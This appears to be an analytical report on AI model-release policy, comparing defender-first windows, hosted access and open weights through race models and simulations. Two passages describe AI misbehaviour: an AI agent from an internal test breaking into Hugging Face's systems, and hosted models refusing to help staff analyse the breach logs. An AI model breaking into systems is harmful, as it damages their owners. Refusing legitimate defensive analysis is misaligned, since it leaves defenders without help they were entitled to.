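In Commey's example, defenders take two years on average ($\mu=0.5$), adversaries take three months ($\lambda=4$), and the window of private access lasts one year. The defenders finish first only 11% of the time. Extending the window hardly helps, because their chance would still be about 11% with no public release. If they cut their average time to three months, they would finish first about half the time. For these defenders, spending money on testing and installing fixes would help far more than a longer window.

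The formula covers a single defence by a typical recipient. Commey leaves out fixes that don't work and leaks from the selected defenders, either of which would make a real head start less likely.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) examines the same policy with a more detailed model of the race. An adversary must find a flaw and write a program that exploits it. A defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a fix, which users take about nine more weeks to install. Each side makes one attempt a week at its current step, so a step whose attempts succeed with probability $\kappa$ takes $1/\kappa$ weeks on average.

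For Claude Mythos Preview, they estimate weekly success rates of 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an attack, 0.31 for writing a fix and 0.37 for testing it. Shipping the fix takes one week. An attacker with the model therefore needs $1/0.31+1/0.26$, or about 7.1 weeks. The table compares this with the times for the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker is ready after | Defender ships a fix after |
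|---|---|---|
| Nobody; both sides use Opus 4.6 | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving both sides the better model speeds up the attacker more than the defender, so the attacker's lead grows from 1.5 weeks to about three. On average, the defender finishes first only when the attacker has to keep using the older model. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the defenders' welfare depends much more on the gap between the two sides' models than on how good the models are.

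In the full model, attackers can also study a published fix to find the flaw behind it. With two flaws to fix, the best policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders 24 weeks of exclusive access. A separate test with one flaw varied the success rates at random. Some period of early access was still best in 95% of trials, but the median period was only 12 weeks.

These results are less solid than they look. A panel of five simulated security experts, all run on GPT-5.1, produced the success rates by converting benchmark scores into weekly probabilities. The researchers also chose the cost of delay from the range in which early access was neither worthless nor worth extending indefinitely. Early access remained preferable across a range of costs, but the 168-day figure depends directly on the cost they chose.

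They also assume that attackers get the better model only when its developer releases it, but OpenAI released the comparable GPT-5.5 after 16 days, although with safeguards. Commey's substitution rate accounts for such substitutes. If attackers wait six months on average for a substitute, there is only about a 40% chance that they still lack one after 168 days.

### Four policies compared

Commey also builds a larger model that compares four policies: controlled access through the developer's servers, a defender-first window followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions. It includes the benefits of wide access, the harm done by opportunists, and the permanent harm done by publishing weights. In the model, harm grows more than proportionally with adversaries' lead over defenders.

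Commey gave each of the thirteen uncertain inputs a range, spread 2,048 combinations evenly across those ranges, and recorded which policy performed best for each combination. He then repeated this with wider ranges.

| Policy | Best in this share of settings | With wider ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Defenders first, then open weights with safeguards | 31.3% | 23.7% |
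| Controlled access | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of input combinations, and nobody knows how likely each combination is, so the 43.6% in the first row is not the probability that publishing with safeguards is best. The percentages also depend on the ranges Commey chose. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when he narrowed the ranges and in 32.3% when he widened them.

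Controlled access was best in 25.3% of settings in the quarter with the slowest adversaries and 12.9% in the quarter with the fastest. The share where it was best rose from 2.5% to 38.2% between the quarters with the least and the most opportunistic misuse, and fell from 31.5% to 6.5% as the general benefits of release grew. In these settings, the number of opportunists and the value of open weights to everyone else mattered more than how quickly capable groups can build a substitute, which is the focus of arguments from replication.

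In Commey's analysis, weights with safeguards are often better than unrestricted weights, even though he assumes that sophisticated users can remove the safeguards. In his main example, safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's defensive value by 13%. Unrestricted weights could be better if there were less misuse to deter or if safeguards obstructed defenders more.

The best policy in the main example was a defender-first window of 1.72 years, which was slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey warns against treating that length as advice, since it is close to the two-year limit he imposed.

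### Falling costs and the time to adapt

A constant substitution rate does not account for the falling cost of training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. The access effect lets more people train a model of a given quality. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets everyone, including the companies already ahead, train a better model for the same money.

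They illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, each with a fixed budget. As efficiency improves, the large developer reaches a new capability first, then the company, then the individual. By the time the individual reaches it, the large developer has a more capable model. In terms of Commey's model, the individual's rate of training a substitute from scratch is almost zero for years, then rises steeply once the individual can afford the training.

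The leaders therefore usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and they can use their better models to prepare defences before the capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues see two main limits to this. On some tasks, improving the model eventually stops helping, and the followers catch up. Some capabilities favour attackers so strongly that a better model doesn't help the defender enough. Even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker one.

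The policy researcher Helen Toner argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that controlling the most advanced models is feasible for a while because they need enormous computing clusters. But the same trend makes it harder every year to keep a fixed capability out of reach, such as the ability to help a novice attack a power grid. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

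Toner calls the time before a capability becomes widely available an adaptation buffer. It starts when people can clearly foresee what criminals will soon be able to do, and ends when criminals can do it. A developer can lengthen the buffer by withholding weights for a while. Researchers can also lengthen it by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, for instance through trials that measure how much a model helps novices with dangerous biology.

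Many of the preparations she suggests don't require AI. Governments could train the operators of power and water systems, plan for recovery after a large cyberattack, stockpile protective equipment, or screen orders for synthetic DNA. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) similarly argue for reducing the harm from a given level of diffusion, because limiting diffusion becomes less practical as the number of developers grows and blocks beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

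Toner doesn't claim that adaptation will be enough. Progress could be so fast that the buffer is too short, or a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking. Some habits also take far longer to change than software, as in Shevlane and Dafoe's example of the imitated voice. Toner's argument concerns human misuse, and she is less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that escape human control.

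### What withholding costs

Outside researchers lose the most direct form of access to a model when its developer withholds the weights. Kapoor and colleagues note that several kinds of research on how models work and how safe they are require weights. Hosted access is a poor substitute because developers retire old models, so later researchers can't repeat an experiment, and safety filters block some legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behavior, including abuse. Even with published weights, researchers can't trace a model's biases to their source without the training data, which developers of open-weight models often keep private.

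The forum post *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* makes a broader case for these benefits. It argues that open-weight models at the level it considers reduce the risk of losing control of AI by supporting outside safety research and making the public more aware of what AI can do. That awareness could also make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power. The post concedes that outsiders could use the same weights to speed up AI development, which it considers probably harmful overall, and it doesn't fully justify its estimate of how the benefits and harms balance.

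Withholding also concentrates power, because the developer of a closed model alone decides what the model may do. When many products rely on the same few models, one fault can affect them all. Open weights let other companies adapt a model and compete with its developer's products, but Kapoor and colleagues doubt that open weights do much to reduce concentration in the markets for chips and computing.

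A company's interests may not lead it to withhold the right amount. Commey points out that a developer selling hosted access profits from withholding whether or not it makes anyone safer, and may therefore withhold too much. A company that wants to undercut a rival's product, or to make its own model the standard, may release too much if the harm from misuse falls on other people. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative may make AI use harder to observe without proportionately reducing the risk.

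Defenders can lose time as well. In July 2026 an AI agent from an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff investigating the breach tried hosted language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but these refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves, which also kept the sensitive records inside the company.

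As Commey says, one incident can't show how often this happens or how much delay the refusals caused. The incident also doesn't imply that every developer should publish its weights. Hugging Face recommended keeping the safeguards on hosted models and having a tested model of one's own in reserve. A developer could also give identified emergency teams a version with fewer restrictions.

### Which inputs replication can supply

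Past replications reveal some weaknesses in Commey's assumptions. At a constant rate of 2 a year, an adversary has nearly a 4% chance of getting a substitute in the first week, the same as in any later week if it still has none, but nobody could have rebuilt GPT-2 in a week in February 2019. If everyone instead had to wait exactly six months, the average wait at that rate, nobody would have a substitute after three months, whereas the constant rate implies that 39% would. Constant rates therefore tend to understate what withholding achieves early on. They can also overstate what it achieves later, because they imply that some actors are still waiting when those actors could have bought a cheap training run or downloaded a model.

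Actors don't find substitutes independently, either. The Brown students used Grover's code, and once they published their copy of GPT-2, attackers and defenders could download it on the same day. In the defender-first formula, such a release ends the defenders' head start everywhere at once.

Commey also assumes that an actor either has a substitute or lacks one. Leahy's poor copy of GPT-2 and Kimi K3's single completed attack fall in between. A single rate can't describe both an attacker who needs to succeed only once and an attacker who needs to succeed reliably.

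The larger problem is that Commey's numbers are only illustrative. He lists six quantities that nobody has measured, and replication can help measure only some of them.

| Quantity | What the evidence offers |
|---|---|
| Time for sophisticated adversaries to get a substitute | Dates on which companies and students succeeded, but none for intelligence agencies or criminal groups |
| Time and cost for different defenders to get one | Training costs and the release dates of downloadable models, but not legal or staffing delays |
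| Time from access to a working defence | Nothing from replication; records of software fixes help |
| Number of attackers who depend on public release, and the harm they do | Little beyond scattered reports of misuse |
| Extra defensive work from wider access, and how attack and defence compare in cost | Almost nothing |
| How often hosted safeguards block defenders, and for how long | Individual cases such as Hugging Face's |

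Records of software fixes give a rough estimate for the third row. Between May and November 2026, open-source maintainers fixed 532 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported, while an average of about 3,000 were waiting to be fixed. That is about 0.4 fixes per waiting flaw per year, close to the rate for the slow defenders in Commey's 11% example. The records miss some fixes, and they don't cover the companies in Glasswing, some of which worked much faster.

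For people who have to download a substitute, the measured lag gives a first guess at $\lambda$. AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking. If that is the average wait, $\lambda$ is between 1.7 and 3 a year, and release would add between 0.22 and 0.42 after six months and between 0.05 and 0.18 after a year. But the wait for the newest model could be longer than the measured lag.

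The replication rate is hard to estimate from individual cases. The first downloadable copy of GPT-2 took 189 days, which suggests a rate of about 1.9 a year, but the 95% interval from this one observation runs from 0.05 to 7.1. At the low end, release would still have added 0.95 after a year, and at the high end less than 0.001. Further cases would narrow the interval only if the models were similar in cost and openness, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 were not.
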